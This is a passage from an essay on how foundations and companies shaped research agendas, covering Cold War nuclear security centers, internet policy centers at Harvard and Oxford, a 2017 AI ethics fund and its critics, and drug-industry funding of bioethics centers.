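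Doty began planning a journal as soon as the Harvard center opened. Colleagues warned him that few people would buy it and advised him to call it *National Security*, but he chose *International Security*, and the first issue appeared in the summer of 1976. Within two years it had more than three thousand subscribers and MIT Press had agreed to publish it. Its early contributors included former secretary of defense Robert McNamara, Israeli politician Shimon Peres, and Paul Nitze, a veteran official who distrusted Soviet intentions. Walt (2026) recalls in *International Security at Fifty Years* that the journal's founders hoped to revitalize the academic study of security.

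By 2012 nearly 300 authors a year were competing for about 20 places in the journal. In the Belfer Center's *Paul Doty's Legacy Lives on Through Influential Journal*, Miller says that the fellowships make his center "one of the primary arbiters of young talent in the field" and that the journal makes it a primary arbiter of scholarship. A young scholar who wanted to work on nuclear weapons had good reason to learn what the center's directors and editors found interesting.

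The centers also supplied the government with staff. Blinken reported in 1982 that about 35 percent of Harvard's research fellows ended up in Washington, on congressional staffs or in the Defense Department and other parts of the executive branch. Joseph Nye, who had helped write an influential study of nuclear power, became a deputy undersecretary of state under President Carter and led the White House group on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Fewer people made the move under Reagan because, as Doty put it, there wasn't much going on in arms control. Two members of these centers later became secretary of defense, William Perry from Stanford and Ashton Carter from Harvard. None came from Cornell, which was an hour's drive from a major highway and less interested in advising officials.

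### MacArthur's program

The MacArthur Foundation entered the field in 1984, after three of its board members, Wiesner, the polio researcher Jonas Salk and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, had spent two years planning the program. They chose Ruth Adams, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to run it. She had been the only woman and the only non-scientist at the first Pugwash conference in 1957. MacArthur committed $25 million over three years, which *Physics Today* calculated would roughly double what all foundations spent on international security.

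Harvard, MIT and Stanford each got $250,000 a year for three years and could spend it largely as they chose, so the grants were close to core support. Harvard divided its $750,000 among graduate research, a new society of fellows in international studies and the journal. The journal got $150,000 to help maintain its quality without drawing down the center's endowment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*.

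These three grants made up only 9 percent of the program. A quarter of the money, $6.24 million, went to the Social Science Research Council, a national body that supports scholars in many disciplines, for 34 fellowships a year over five years, or about 170 in all. The council, which was outside the established centers, chose the fellows. MacArthur also supported universities that had done less in the field, including Michigan and Maryland. In seven years Adams helped give out $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $203,000 each. They included Harvard and Cornell, and individuals such as Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Adams encouraged work in anthropology, sociology and literature, which had seldom had a place in nuclear policy.

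The program was wider than Ford's, but its first round left out most activist groups, partly, Wiesner said, because there were too many of them. The only clear exception was a fund of the Federation of American Scientists, which got $100,000 a year for three years. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to avoid hundreds of small applications, but in the mid-1980s many of the people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons worked for activist groups.

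### Managing the weapons or abolishing them

Arms control and disarmament lead to different research questions. Someone who studies arms control wants a stable balance, in which neither side gains by attacking first because the other could still strike back. They therefore ask how many missiles each side needs, which new weapons threaten either side's ability to retaliate, and how to check by satellite that both sides keep to a limit. Someone who studies disarmament has to ask how inspectors could confirm that no warheads remain, who would act against a state that hid some, and what would protect countries that now rely on a nuclear ally.

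In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal argued against arms control, saying that the treaties of the 1970s codified the arms race instead of ending it and that the superpowers piled up tens of thousands of warheads while they negotiated. Some on the American right also opposed arms control because they thought the country could win an unrestrained arms race and shouldn't negotiate at all. The centers stood between these camps. Michael Nacht, the Harvard center's associate director, told Blinken that others saw it as "quite dovish by the hawks and quite hawkish by the doves", and thought this gave it credibility. This suggests that the center was independent of both camps, though a middle position can still depend on which views the debate includes.

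Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist to whom Sargent Shriver had written about bioethics, opened Stanford's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, for the year to February 1977, with an essay on the purpose of arms control. Some people, he wrote, regard weapons as evil and accept limits as a compromise on the way to disarmament. Others hope for a world government and see arms control as a trial of international law. A third group treats it as part of military policy, because a bargain that each side can verify is cheaper and more reliable than an arms race. Lederberg then discussed an article in *International Security* in which the political theorist Hedley Bull argued that bargains between superpowers strengthen the assumption that the existing distribution of power is adequate, so arms control might succeed at the expense of smaller countries. Lederberg replied that in less stable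 times the great powers had simply taken what they wanted from weaker ones. He was more critical of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), then under way. He thought that at best their limits had sped up improvements in the quality of weapons, and at worst they had set a minimum as well as a maximum for the size of the arsenals.

A center afraid of its funder probably would not have sent this. But Lederberg then asked that high priority be given to the danger of weapons in space, a classic arms control problem, and did not propose research on disarmament. Such weapons might attack the satellites that each side used to check on the other.

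The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* gives the clearest picture of what the fellows studied, listing the research interests of thirty people at the Harvard program. Nine worked on the spread of nuclear weapons or nuclear technology to more countries. Others studied Soviet policy, the defense of Europe or the politics of energy, and Gene Sharp studied nonviolent struggle. Five listed disarmament. David Tarr, from the University of Wisconsin, was studying alternatives to relying on nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to prevent an attack, and had reviewed Myrdal's book. Jane Sharp was studying steps a country could take without negotiating. Randall Forsberg was assessing whether disarmament was desirable and feasible.

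The center did let people study abolition. But Forsberg and Jane Sharp were graduate students at other universities, Tarr stayed for one term, and a fourth member of the group was a Pakistani diplomat on leave from his ministry. None of the four people who held a director's title listed disarmament among their interests. Those who studied it eventually left, and the center had no senior scholar to supervise the next student interested in disarmament. Forsberg later founded the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies, which was independent of any university, and drafted the proposal behind the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s. *Grant Program Disarmament*, a smaller foundation's list of awards, includes grants to the institute, for its survey of military forces and their alternatives, and to Musicians Against Nuclear Arms.

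Scholars had given more attention to disarmament in earlier work funded by Ford. The papers of Doty's Soviet-American study include a 1963 paper by Franklin Long on immediate steps toward general and complete disarmament, and a 1964 paper by his Soviet counterpart on the most rational ways of achieving it. Both governments officially endorsed that goal at the time, and scholars who wanted to talk to Soviet scientists could hardly ignore it. By the 1970s the governments were negotiating ceilings on weapons instead, and the scholars had largely shifted their attention too. Stanford's program had "Arms Control and Disarmament" in its title when Lederberg wrote his essay, but when it became a permanent center in 1983, it was named the Center for International Security and Arms Control. Names are weak evidence of what people study, but this change is consistent with the shift in policy.

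Martin Sherwin, a historian of the arms race, told Blinken that a research center helps most when it is a serious critic, and that critics need not "share the assumptions of people whose work you are evaluating". Miller, the editor of *International Security*, told Blinken that the journal went out of its way to publish all sides of an issue, though those sides may have had a good deal in common. In *International Security at Twenty-five*, Miller acknowledged the journal's early preoccupation with the Cold War, above all the Soviet-American nuclear rivalry. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson criticized the journal in an essay titled "Missing the End of the Cold War in International Security". CISAC's *Institutions and Organizations* lists that essay as reading for a seminar at which Miller spoke, so the journal's editors at least faced the criticism in public.

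### "Stability at low numbers"

Nuclear abolition returned to respectable debate in 2007, when four former officials, Kissinger, Perry, George Shultz and Sam Nunn, called for a world without nuclear weapons. President Obama endorsed the goal in Prague two years later. Judith Reppy of Cornell and the political scientist Catherine Kelleher organized a project on the idea, with a Carnegie Corporation grant to Kelleher. It produced a course in Italy and a book in 2011. In 2015 Reppy and Kelleher asked the MacArthur Foundation for money to continue, and its staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers".

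This is the best-documented case in which a funder in the field asked scholars to replace a question about abolishing nuclear weapons with one about managing them. The account comes from the applicants, and MacArthur's staff might have described the conversation differently. The request also had a respectable reason behind it, since small arsenals carry their own risks. Fifty hidden warheads would matter little if each superpower had 5,000, but could decide a war if each had a hundred. A smaller arsenal is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of arms control theory, had argued in 2009 that a world without nuclear weapons might be less stable than one in which each side could destroy the other. Countries have to pass through low numbers to reach zero, so even supporters of abolition need to know whether low numbers are safe.

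A study of stability with small arsenals can find that two hundred warheads are safer than two thousand, but it can't find that zero would be safer still. Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, uses the term "nuclear eternity" for the underlying assumption that Cold War theories of deterrence are sound and that the main task is to keep more countries from getting the weapons. This assumption tends to reinforce itself, because funders who think abolition is unrealistic pay for little research on how it might work, and the lack of research then makes it look unrealistic to later funders. This doesn't show that abolition is feasible, but it does make the scarcity of research poor evidence against it.

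MacArthur's other nuclear grants fit his description fairly well. Managing the Atom, a Harvard project that worked mainly within Cold War theories of deterrence, received $20.4 million from the foundation between 1987 and 2021. In 2015 MacArthur moved from many small grants to a $100 million program it called a "Big Bet". Six years later it acknowledged in its own evaluation that the world's efforts to control nuclear weapons were considerably weaker than when the program began. In 2022, as it prepared to leave the field, MacArthur created a research network on rethinking nuclear deterrence and chose Managing the Atom to run it. The project's researchers may be well placed to find faults in theories they have worked with for decades, but they also have the most to lose by finding them.

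### Critics with foundation money

The best-known counterexample to this criticism is Cornell's study of the air war in Indochina, which showed that Long's Peace Studies Program was not a tool of the Pentagon. In this study, the program's first research project, physicists and political scientists used public sources to estimate civilian casualties from American bombing. They also examined the long-term environmental damage, which was unusual at the time. The contributors opposed the war, but many readers considered the study the most detailed and objective account of the bombing, and American military academies still assigned it decades later.

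The study is weaker evidence about Ford, because it appeared in 1972, the year before Ford's grant. Ford was willing to support a program with this record, which counts in its favor, but it did not fund the study and gave Harvard seven and a half times as much. The study also dealt with conventional bombs. It shows that scholars could criticize how the United States fought a war, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would pay them to plan for a world without nuclear weapons.

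The physicists' campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative came later and did involve foundation money. President Reagan announced the plan, which opponents nicknamed "Star Wars", in 1983. It was meant to stop Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Cornell had several experts on missile defense, and MacArthur supported a number of physicists who combined research on nuclear policy with activism. They considered the plan technically infeasible and dangerous. A country with even a partial shield might hope to strike first and then block the few missiles its victim had left. The other side would have to assume this and build more missiles, which would make reductions harder to negotiate.

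Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a national boycott of the program. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the country's top 20 physics departments had pledged not to work on it, as had a majority of faculty members in 120 other physics and engineering departments. They did so even though their discipline had depended on government research money since the war. MacArthur can't take much credit for the numbers, since most of the signers had probably never received a grant from it, but it did help support some of the experts whose arguments the campaign used.

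The boycott is evidence against the charge that foundation money made scholars timid toward the government. It is weaker evidence against the charge about abolition, because the physicists' main strategic argument, that the shield would dangerously upset the balance of retaliation, came from arms control. Many of them probably wanted far deeper cuts than the treaties offered, and some were committed antinuclear activists, but they united around an argument that Doty's center could have made.

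Work at Harvard and Stanford also complicates the criticism. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Harvard researchers helped devise the Nunn-Lugar program, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Belfer Center calls the law "a direct result of our work". Even if that claims too much, people trained to manage arsenals evidently had skills useful for destroying them. At Stanford, Perry and Sidney Drell, a physicist and one of the center's first two directors, later joined Shultz in working to eliminate nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after long careers, when no foundation could threaten their reputations.

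### The pull of Washington

Funders' preferences are only one explanation for what the centers left out. A center that placed a third of its fellows in Washington had reason to study the questions officials would ask them, and no agency was hiring people to plan for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Bioethicists had faced the same incentive when Congress wanted rules for experiments on people. In arms control, the donor's influence is even harder to separate from the government's, because Ford's stated purpose was to supply experts who could advise on policy.

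Peace research institutes opened in Copenhagen, Oslo, Stockholm, Frankfurt and Hamburg during the 1960s, but neither the federal government nor the states paid for anything similar in the United States. A survey published in 1998 found that European peace studies programs generally had their own faculty and enough money to keep going, while North American ones often did not. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress created in 1984, at first did little for universities beyond supporting doctoral students. American scholars of peace therefore depended more on a handful of foundations. When the Cold War ended, Ford turned to domestic problems, and MacArthur broadened its program to include migration, refugees and the environment. Money for studying nonviolence or the ethics of war became harder to find.

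The supply of nuclear experts also depended on which threats were getting attention. *The Future of Security Studies* (Peach and Poulin 2026), an account of a December 2025 meeting of scholars, reports that nuclear expertise declined in the early 2000s as attention shifted to terrorism. Nuclear weapons are again central to international politics, and fewer people can analyze them. Bundy and Doty also worried about a shortage of experts in 1973, but MacArthur has since stopped funding the field.

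## How did Harvard's Berkman Center influence the questions of internet policy?

Internet policy is the study of how laws, companies and technical standards should govern what people do online. At Harvard it began with a class, and two law professors and a few students were already working on the subject when the Berkman family funded a center in 1997. The gift therefore expanded an agenda that the scholars had mostly chosen themselves. They cared most about copyright, free speech and keeping the network open to anyone who wanted to build on it. Dozens of universities set up similar centers, although Oxford's studied rather different questions. In 2017 donors chose Harvard's center to help lead a new field, the ethics of AI, and within three years a former insider accused the field of helping technology companies avoid regulation.

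### A class, a gift and a chair

In 1994 Charles Nesson and Arthur Miller, professors at Harvard Law School, organized a seminar on law, technology and society with four students. The Berkman Klein Center's *Timeline*, a working draft that staff compiled later, dates the seminar to February 1995. A graduate of the school paid for some of the travel. One of the students, Jonathan Zittrain, knew more about online communities than his teachers did. In *Berkman@10*, the center's tenth-anniversary report, the social scientist Dorothy Zinberg recalls that Nesson interrupted an early lecture to check a point with Zittrain.

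Nesson and Zittrain opened a small center on law and technology in the corner of an office in 1996. The Berkmans agreed to fund it in February 1997, and Harvard announced the gift in March 1998. Jack Berkman, a 1929 graduate of the law school, had built a business in radio, television, cable, paging and mobile phones, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Berkman Gift of $5.4 Million to Support Professorship for Entrepreneurial Legal Studies*. He had died by the time of the announcement, and the $5.4 million combined a gift and a bequest from him and his wife, Lillian. It paid for a new professorship and the center, which took the family's name. Harvard gave the chair to Lawrence Lessig, a scholar of contracts and constitutional law who had joined the faculty in 1997.

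The sum was modest for funding both a professor and a center. If Harvard had invested all of it, a 4.5 percent payout would have yielded $243,000 a year. Ten years later the center had 20 full-time staff and about 30 fellows a year, so most of its money must have come from elsewhere. Its anniversary report lists 36 foundations, nonprofits and public bodies, along with 22 companies, as partners or sponsors.

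Jack's son Myles said the center's work would reflect his father's passion for new technology and "the businesses built around them". The family was still in the wireless business and might have wanted a center for telecommunications law or for entrepreneurs. Little of the center's early work fits that description. Nesson called it an "entrepreneurial non-profit", by which he meant that its members would make things. Since nobody had yet recorded what they wanted to learn, he wrote, their method was "to build out into the space, record as we go, self-study, and publish". They would also ask whether cyberspace needed laws at all.

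### Why a law school became the host

The web reached the public in the early 1990s, and existing law on copyright, libel and broadcasting fit it badly. Culture Digitally's *The Post-Program Era*, an essay on the rise of these centers, adds that professors at elite American law schools by then saw themselves as scholars who borrow from every discipline and were used to founding centers for whatever interested them. Harvard also had no department of communication or library science to claim the subject, because elite universities had long looked down on both as vocational. The University of California, Berkeley opened a center on law and technology in 1995, and Yale Law School started its Information Society Project in the same year as Harvard's center.

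Some lawyers doubted that internet law was a distinct subject. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, had said that law schools no more needed a course on it than one on the law of the horse. Lessig used the phrase as the title of a paper arguing that cyberspace could teach lawyers something general about regulation. Software constrains people much as law does. A statute can forbid children to enter a pornographic site, and a program can keep them out without a court or a vote. In a 1998 paper, Lessig compared a law that made such sites check their visitors' age with filtering software that blocked pages for the user. He concluded that the filters were the greater danger to free speech, since they could block any kind of material without the reader knowing. He developed the argument in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the best-known book to come out of the center's early years.

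The idea gave law professors a reason to study how engineers design networks, and to take part in that work. Being based in a law school also shaped the center's questions. Lawyers look for disputed rules, whereas a sociology department might have begun by asking who was online. In the late 1990s the disputes were over speech and copyright. In 1996 Congress passed a law to restrict online pornography, and the Supreme Court struck down part of it a year later. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the software locks on copyrighted works and extended copyright by twenty years.

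### Lawsuits and tools

The center's members fought the copyright extension in court. In January 1999 they started Openlaw, a project that drafted legal arguments on a public website, where anyone could suggest examples or improvements. Its main case was Eric Eldred's. He published out-of-copyright books online and would have to wait another twenty years for more books to lose copyright. Lessig argued the case before the Supreme Court in October 2002 and lost.

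Copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a doctrine called fair use, but its limits are so uncertain that a user may need years of litigation to find them. In 2001, Lessig and others founded Creative Commons, a charity, with the help of the center's fellows and students. It offered free standard licenses that let authors permit copying in advance. By 2007 the licenses covered more than 60 million online documents, and the BBC and MIT were using them.

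Other projects gathered evidence. Starting in 2002, Chilling Effects, led by Wendy Seltzer, one of the center's first students, collected letters in which companies demanded that people take material off the internet. Seltzer later received two such demands after posting a clip of the National Football League's copyright warning from the Super Bowl broadcast. Zittrain and Benjamin Edelman, a student, documented which websites Saudi Arabia and China blocked, and the center then joined the universities of Toronto, Cambridge and Oxford in a larger study of government filtering. The law school's clinic for internet cases, the first of its kind according to Harvard Law School's *Cyberlaw Clinic turns 20*, began with a handful of students in Zittrain's class in 1999.

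Scholars who build what they study have a stake in its success, whoever pays them. William Fisher, the center's faculty director, proposed a new way to pay musicians and filmmakers for digital copies. His colleagues turned the idea into a project with a grant from the MacArthur Foundation, and the project became a company, Noank Media, with millions of dollars in venture capital. The center would have found it awkward to conclude that the idea did not work. Its record on ICANN, the organization that oversees internet domain names, is more reassuring. Members of the center helped to set up ICANN and moderated one of its first public meetings in 1998, but in 2004 John Palfrey, the center's executive director, wrote in the subtitle of a paper that ICANN's attempt at global internet democracy had failed.

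### How the format spread

Lessig soon left for Stanford, where he founded a Center for Internet and Society in 2000, according to Stanford CIS. It followed Harvard's pattern closely, with a clinic that represented clients and later a project to defend fair use in court. New York University, Michigan State and the University of Ottawa opened similar institutes. In 2012 the centers formed an international network, which grew to about 60 members in 34 countries, more than half of them in Europe and only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

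Culture Digitally attributes this growth to an easily copied format of affiliated professors from across a university, visiting fellows, and frequent talks and reports for the general public. A center with few professors of its own can take up a new subject as soon as it finds a fellow who knows it, and it has little reason to keep an old one. Reports for journalists and officials also do best on questions that are already in the news. Not all of these centers relied on private donors. In 2017 the German government promised €50 million over five years for an institute of this kind in Berlin.

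### Oxford's social-science route

The Oxford Internet Institute opened in 2001 and owed less to law than the Berkman Center did. Culture Digitally says the Berkman Center inspired it, but the institute's founder, the economist Andrew Graham, traced his interest to a course on the internet that he attended at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government in 1994, before the center existed. Graham's *The Origins of the Oxford Internet Institute* (2019) explains that in 1998 he became acting head of Balliol, an Oxford college, on the same day that a building next door fell empty. He thought Balliol should use it for something to do with the internet, but he had no money. In June 2000 Derek Wyatt, a member of parliament, came to Oxford to propose an internet institute. Within a week Graham and a colleague had written a plan, which said that there should be "no capture, especially by donors".

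They found a donor in Dame Stephanie Shirley, who had made her fortune in software. She first said she didn't think it was for her, but agreed to meet Graham that September without any commitment. She questioned him for most of a morning, then turned to her lawyer and asked, "We have done 5, 10 and 25, haven't we?" Graham realized she meant millions. In October her foundation agreed to give £10 million if the government put in about as much. The government gave £5 million at first and never provided the full match.

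Graham says that Shirley made suggestions but never tried to influence the direction of research, only the speed of the work. He is not a neutral source, since he raised the money and ran the institute in its first year, but he checked his account against the documents and with the other participants. A donor also has less need to interfere when she has already chosen a plan she likes, and Shirley was attracted partly because the institute would study society rather than machines. She also liked the address, 1 St Giles, because her late son was named Giles.

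The university's own committees had more effect on the agenda. Graham first proposed an Internet Policy Institute. Fellows of Balliol worried that it might become a think tank, and the word "Policy" soon disappeared from the name. The vice-chancellor, who ran the university, wanted one clear line of authority, which put the institute in the social sciences division. The research committee there asked what students would read and who would supervise them. Graham insisted that the institute be its own department, which later allowed it to admit students and design its own degrees. Its first permanent director, William Dutton, came from communication studies.

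The Oxford Internet Institute's early projects show how it differed from Harvard's Berkman Center. In the summer of 2003, its interviewers visited about 2,000 randomly chosen British households, as the institute's *OII launches Oxford Internet Surveys* describes. They asked who used the internet, for what, and how far they trusted it. According to notes on a talk by Dutton in the Open Rights Group's *Parliament and the Internet*, a repeat survey in 2005 raised the response rate from 66 to 72 percent, and the institute pooled its data with those from 22 other countries. *Current projects in Oxford Internet Institute* (2008) lists other early publications, including a report on the economics of trust online and another on productivity in public services, funded by the network equipment company Cisco.

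Harvard's lawyers tended to start with a rule they thought was wrong and then sue or write software, while Oxford's social scientists started by studying what people did. Each center was likely to miss things the other could see, because a survey can't establish how long copyright should last and a lawsuit won't reveal how many pensioners are offline. The division was never complete, since Harvard held a large conference in 1998 on whether the internet would widen the gap between rich and poor, and Seltzer later spent a term at Oxford.

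### The subjects that came late

Much of internet policy now concerns the market power of large platforms, the workers who depend on them, and the data that companies collect about their users. These subjects were a small part of the Harvard center's early work. The *Timeline* lists 25 papers between 1998 and February 2004. Judging by their titles, eleven are about copyright or about filtering and other controls on speech. One is about the power of a company, Microsoft. Two are about privacy or surveillance, one involving medical records and the other the search for terrorists. None is about labor. These counts are rough, since the *Timeline* is a draft that may omit papers and titles can mislead. A better test of the center's influence would compare the list with what law professors at schools without such a center published in the same years.

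Timing explains much of the gap. Google became a company in September 1998, Facebook started in 2004, and ride-hailing and delivery apps came later still. Microsoft was the dominant technology company of the 1990s, and the center's members did pay attention to it. Zittrain wrote about possible remedies in the government's antitrust case, and The Harvard Crimson reported in 1998 that Lessig had a role in the proceedings. Nesson emailed Bill Gates to suggest that Microsoft solve its "Darth Vader problem" by buying Apple and giving it to a nonprofit.

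Timing is a weaker explanation for the neglect of corporate surveillance, because the center took up privacy at once. Miller taught a free online course on it in 1998, but the center's privacy conference that May was about government databanks and identification. American constitutional law mainly restrains the state, so people trained in it would naturally look there first. Oxford's economists, by contrast, raised a question about markets in their first issue brief, in 2003, asking whether the internet was "still wide open and competitive". Their interest in trust could also mislead them. If the problem is that people do not trust websites enough to use them, the obvious research is on how to reassure them, even though their suspicions may be correct.

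Funding probably reinforced the center's early choices. The Mellon Foundation paid it to study how copyright law affects teaching, and MacArthur and the financier George Soros's foundations paid for its work on government filtering. By 2007 the sponsors also included Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. Search companies copy and link to other people's material, so they had much to gain from looser copyright and an open network, and much less from research on the data they collected. They are unlikely to have set the agenda, though, because Openlaw began when Google was only four months old.

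The founders' hopes may have shaped the center's questions more than any sponsor's did. The center's directors wrote in 2007 that when it was founded, the future of cyberspace had seemed "both boundless and overwhelmingly positive". People who admired the internet looked for threats to it, and found them in Congress, the record industry and foreign censors. Companies that had grown up on the open network looked more like allies, and some employed the center's former students. Alexander Macgillivray, who helped build the center's first website, became a senior lawyer at Google, and a former student who had run Creative Commons went to work for YouTube. By 2007, however, the directors were warning that corporate as well as government interests might try to control the network.

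### The 2017 fund for AI ethics

The Harvard center became the Berkman Klein Center after another gift in 2016. In January 2017 it and the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory for design and technology, became the two academic anchors of a $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The donors wanted to apply the humanities and social sciences to the development of AI, according to the Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). GeekWire reported how much each had promised:

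| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | $10 million |
| Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar | $10 million |
| Knight Foundation | $5 million |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1 million |
| Jim Pallotta, an investor | $1 million |

About three-quarters of the money therefore came from two people who had grown rich on the internet, and Hoffman was also on Microsoft's board. The donors and scholars had existing ties. Knight and the Omidyar Network were among the Harvard center's sponsors in 2007. Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, had been chairman of Creative Commons and sat on Knight's board until 2019. Like the Ford Foundation when it funded Stanford in 1950, the donors were entering a new subject and gave the money to people they already trusted.

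The fund's first grants came to $7.6 million. Of this, $1.7 million went to seven outside organizations, including the Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. The other $5.9 million, or 78 percent, went to Harvard and MIT, although Urs Gasser, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director, called the two universities "only one part of a much larger, ongoing global conversation". The fund paid for advocacy as well as research, whereas MacArthur had left most activist groups out of its first round of nuclear grants. The fund also helped start a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored too.

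In 2021 the foundation that managed the fund's money hired a consultancy, Caribou Digital, to evaluate the results. The consultants read more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews. In a report published by the Knight Foundation (2022), they credited the fund with "vast quantities of assets" (research and other products). They also asked whether these had informed governments and companies or changed what they did. To answer this, they had to reconstruct the fund's theory of how its grants would bring about change, which suggests that its founders had never fully spelled one out. The foundation that managed the money and the Knight Foundation both had a part in the fund, so the report is better evidence of what the grants produced than of whether they produced the right things.

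### The charge against "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame worked on AI ethics as a graduate student in Ito's group for 14 months, and left in August 2019 after Ito acknowledged taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. That December, Ochigame argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) that the new field of ethical AI served a lobbying strategy. A government can leave a technology to companies' voluntary principles, require inexpensive technical adjustments such as tests for bias, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies oppose restrictions and bans, and Ochigame thought that most well-funded research on ethical AI helped them by studying how to make a system fair without first considering whether anyone should use it. With facial recognition, the clearest example, four American cities banned its use by public agencies in 2019, while Microsoft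 lobbied for milder laws that would require testing.

Ochigame's most detailed evidence comes from a dispute over bail in California. A bill there would have replaced cash bail with a system that used algorithms to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use such tools. The Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016. The partnership drafted a statement listing minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. One colleague objected that the draft endorsed the tools by treating bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version added that many experts thought no one should be jailed on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ito complained privately that the partnership would "water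 down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab remained a member.

This is good evidence that companies diluted a position that academics held. It is weaker evidence about the companies' motives, since Ochigame notes that none of the big firms in the partnership sold risk scores to courts. It also concerns the partnership more than the university fund. Ochigame did the critical research inside Ito's group, and believed that the fund's foundation money left Ito free to quit the partnership. By this account, no donor ordered Ito to stay, but he was on friendly terms with executives and investors whom he criticized politely and hoped to ask for money. He described one of them, the co-chairman of a hedge fund, as a "potential funder".

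The argument about agenda-setting is stronger than the one about capture. Ochigame interviewed Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of the 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged her to work on it because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame did not doubt her sincerity, but Microsoft chose to support the one interest of hers that was useful to it.

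Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the partnership's founding co-chairman, did not respond to The Intercept, and Microsoft declined to comment. The partnership's executive director had told a committee of Congress in 2018 that it was only a resource for policymakers. That is hard to reconcile with its staff's remark later that year that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ito's defense, in a message to his group, was that Suleyman had intended something more substantial than "white washing", and that the partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take".

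A better reply is that research on bias does not commit anyone to mild regulation. Evidence that a system makes more mistakes about Black people can support a demand for a better system or for a ban. The four cities passed their bans at the height of the companies' campaign for ethical principles. Ochigame conceded that some of the research was useful and nuanced, especially in the humanities and social sciences. The essay also does not show that legislators would have gone further without the field. The companies' own conduct gives the charge more support. Google published its AI principles during an employee protest over its work for the Pentagon, and Microsoft disbanded in 2023 an ethics group it had created in 2017, according to Public Seminar (2024).

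Although the essay attacked the literature on AI ethics, it was later reprinted in a collection on the subject, *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022). Ochigame pointed out in the essay that Omidyar, one of the fund's donors, also finances The Intercept, which first published it.

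## What happened when companies funded the study of their own products?

The Kennedy and Ford foundations had causes to promote, but they didn't sell products. By 2001, drug and biotechnology companies were helping to pay for several of the bioethics centers that judged their products. A company can punish a center for something it has published, which usually leaves evidence such as a letter or a stopped payment. A company can also influence work before it is published, either by funding scholars whose views suit it or because scholars avoid subjects that might offend it. This kind of influence seldom leaves a record. The best-known disputes, at the Hastings Center, the University of Toronto and Harvard, all concern punishment. Only at the Hastings Center is it well established that a company was responsible.

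### Drug money in bioethics

Boyce (2001), in *And now, ethics for sale?*, reported that the biomedical industry had given bioethics centers at least $2 million in recent years. Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota's Center for Bioethics, became the best-known critic of this money. Elliott (2001), in *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, named many of the companies and the centers they supported:

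| Center | Company support |
|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | Nine companies, including Pfizer, Monsanto and DuPont |
| Stanford University | About $1 million from SmithKline Beecham for a program in genetics |
| Midwest Bioethics Center | $587,870 from the Aventis Pharmaceuticals Foundation for a "Research Integrity Project" |
| Hastings Center | $25,000 a year from Eli Lilly, until 2000 |
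| University of Toronto | A professorship named for the insurer Sun Life |

The Merck Company Foundation had also funded several ethics centers abroad, including ones in Ankara and Pretoria. Toronto is the weakest example on the list, since Sun Life does not make drugs. In a 2002 London Review of Books article, Elliott again listed Toronto among the universities whose centers took drug or biotechnology money, but gave no amount.

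The gifts to Stanford and the Midwest center make up about three-quarters of Boyce's $2 million, so either the money was concentrated in a few places or reporters could not trace much of it. After inflation, the full $2 million was worth only about a third of the Kennedys' first grant to Georgetown. Small sums still mattered because many bioethics centers were in medical schools, which expected their staff to bring in income by treating patients or winning grants, and few philosophers could treat patients.

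Some centers worried about taking the money. Barbara Koenig of Stanford called colleagues around the country for advice before her center accepted SmithKline's gift. Critics told bioethicists that companies would not fund centers they expected to oppose them. If that is right, company funding screens out likely opponents among whole centers as well as among individual scholars.

Companies also paid individuals. Fees ranged from $200 a day to contracts worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a few firms allegedly offered stock options. Arthur Caplan, who directed the Pennsylvania center, advised doctors to refuse gifts from the drug industry while consulting for Pfizer, DuPont and the genetics company Celera. He paid his consulting fees into the center instead of keeping them, so its budget depended partly on his clients.

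### Eli Lilly and the Hastings Center

In 2000 the journal *Hastings Center Report* published a special issue on Prozac, Eli Lilly's antidepressant. Elliott helped put it together. The contributors asked whether doctors were using the drug to treat alienation rather than illness, and whether that was a bad thing. David Healy, a psychiatrist and historian of psychiatry at the University of Wales, thought money and marketing mattered more. In his article, "Good Science or Good Business?", he argued that companies sold psychiatric illnesses to sell the drugs for them. He also wrote that there were good grounds to believe Prozac could make some patients suicidal.

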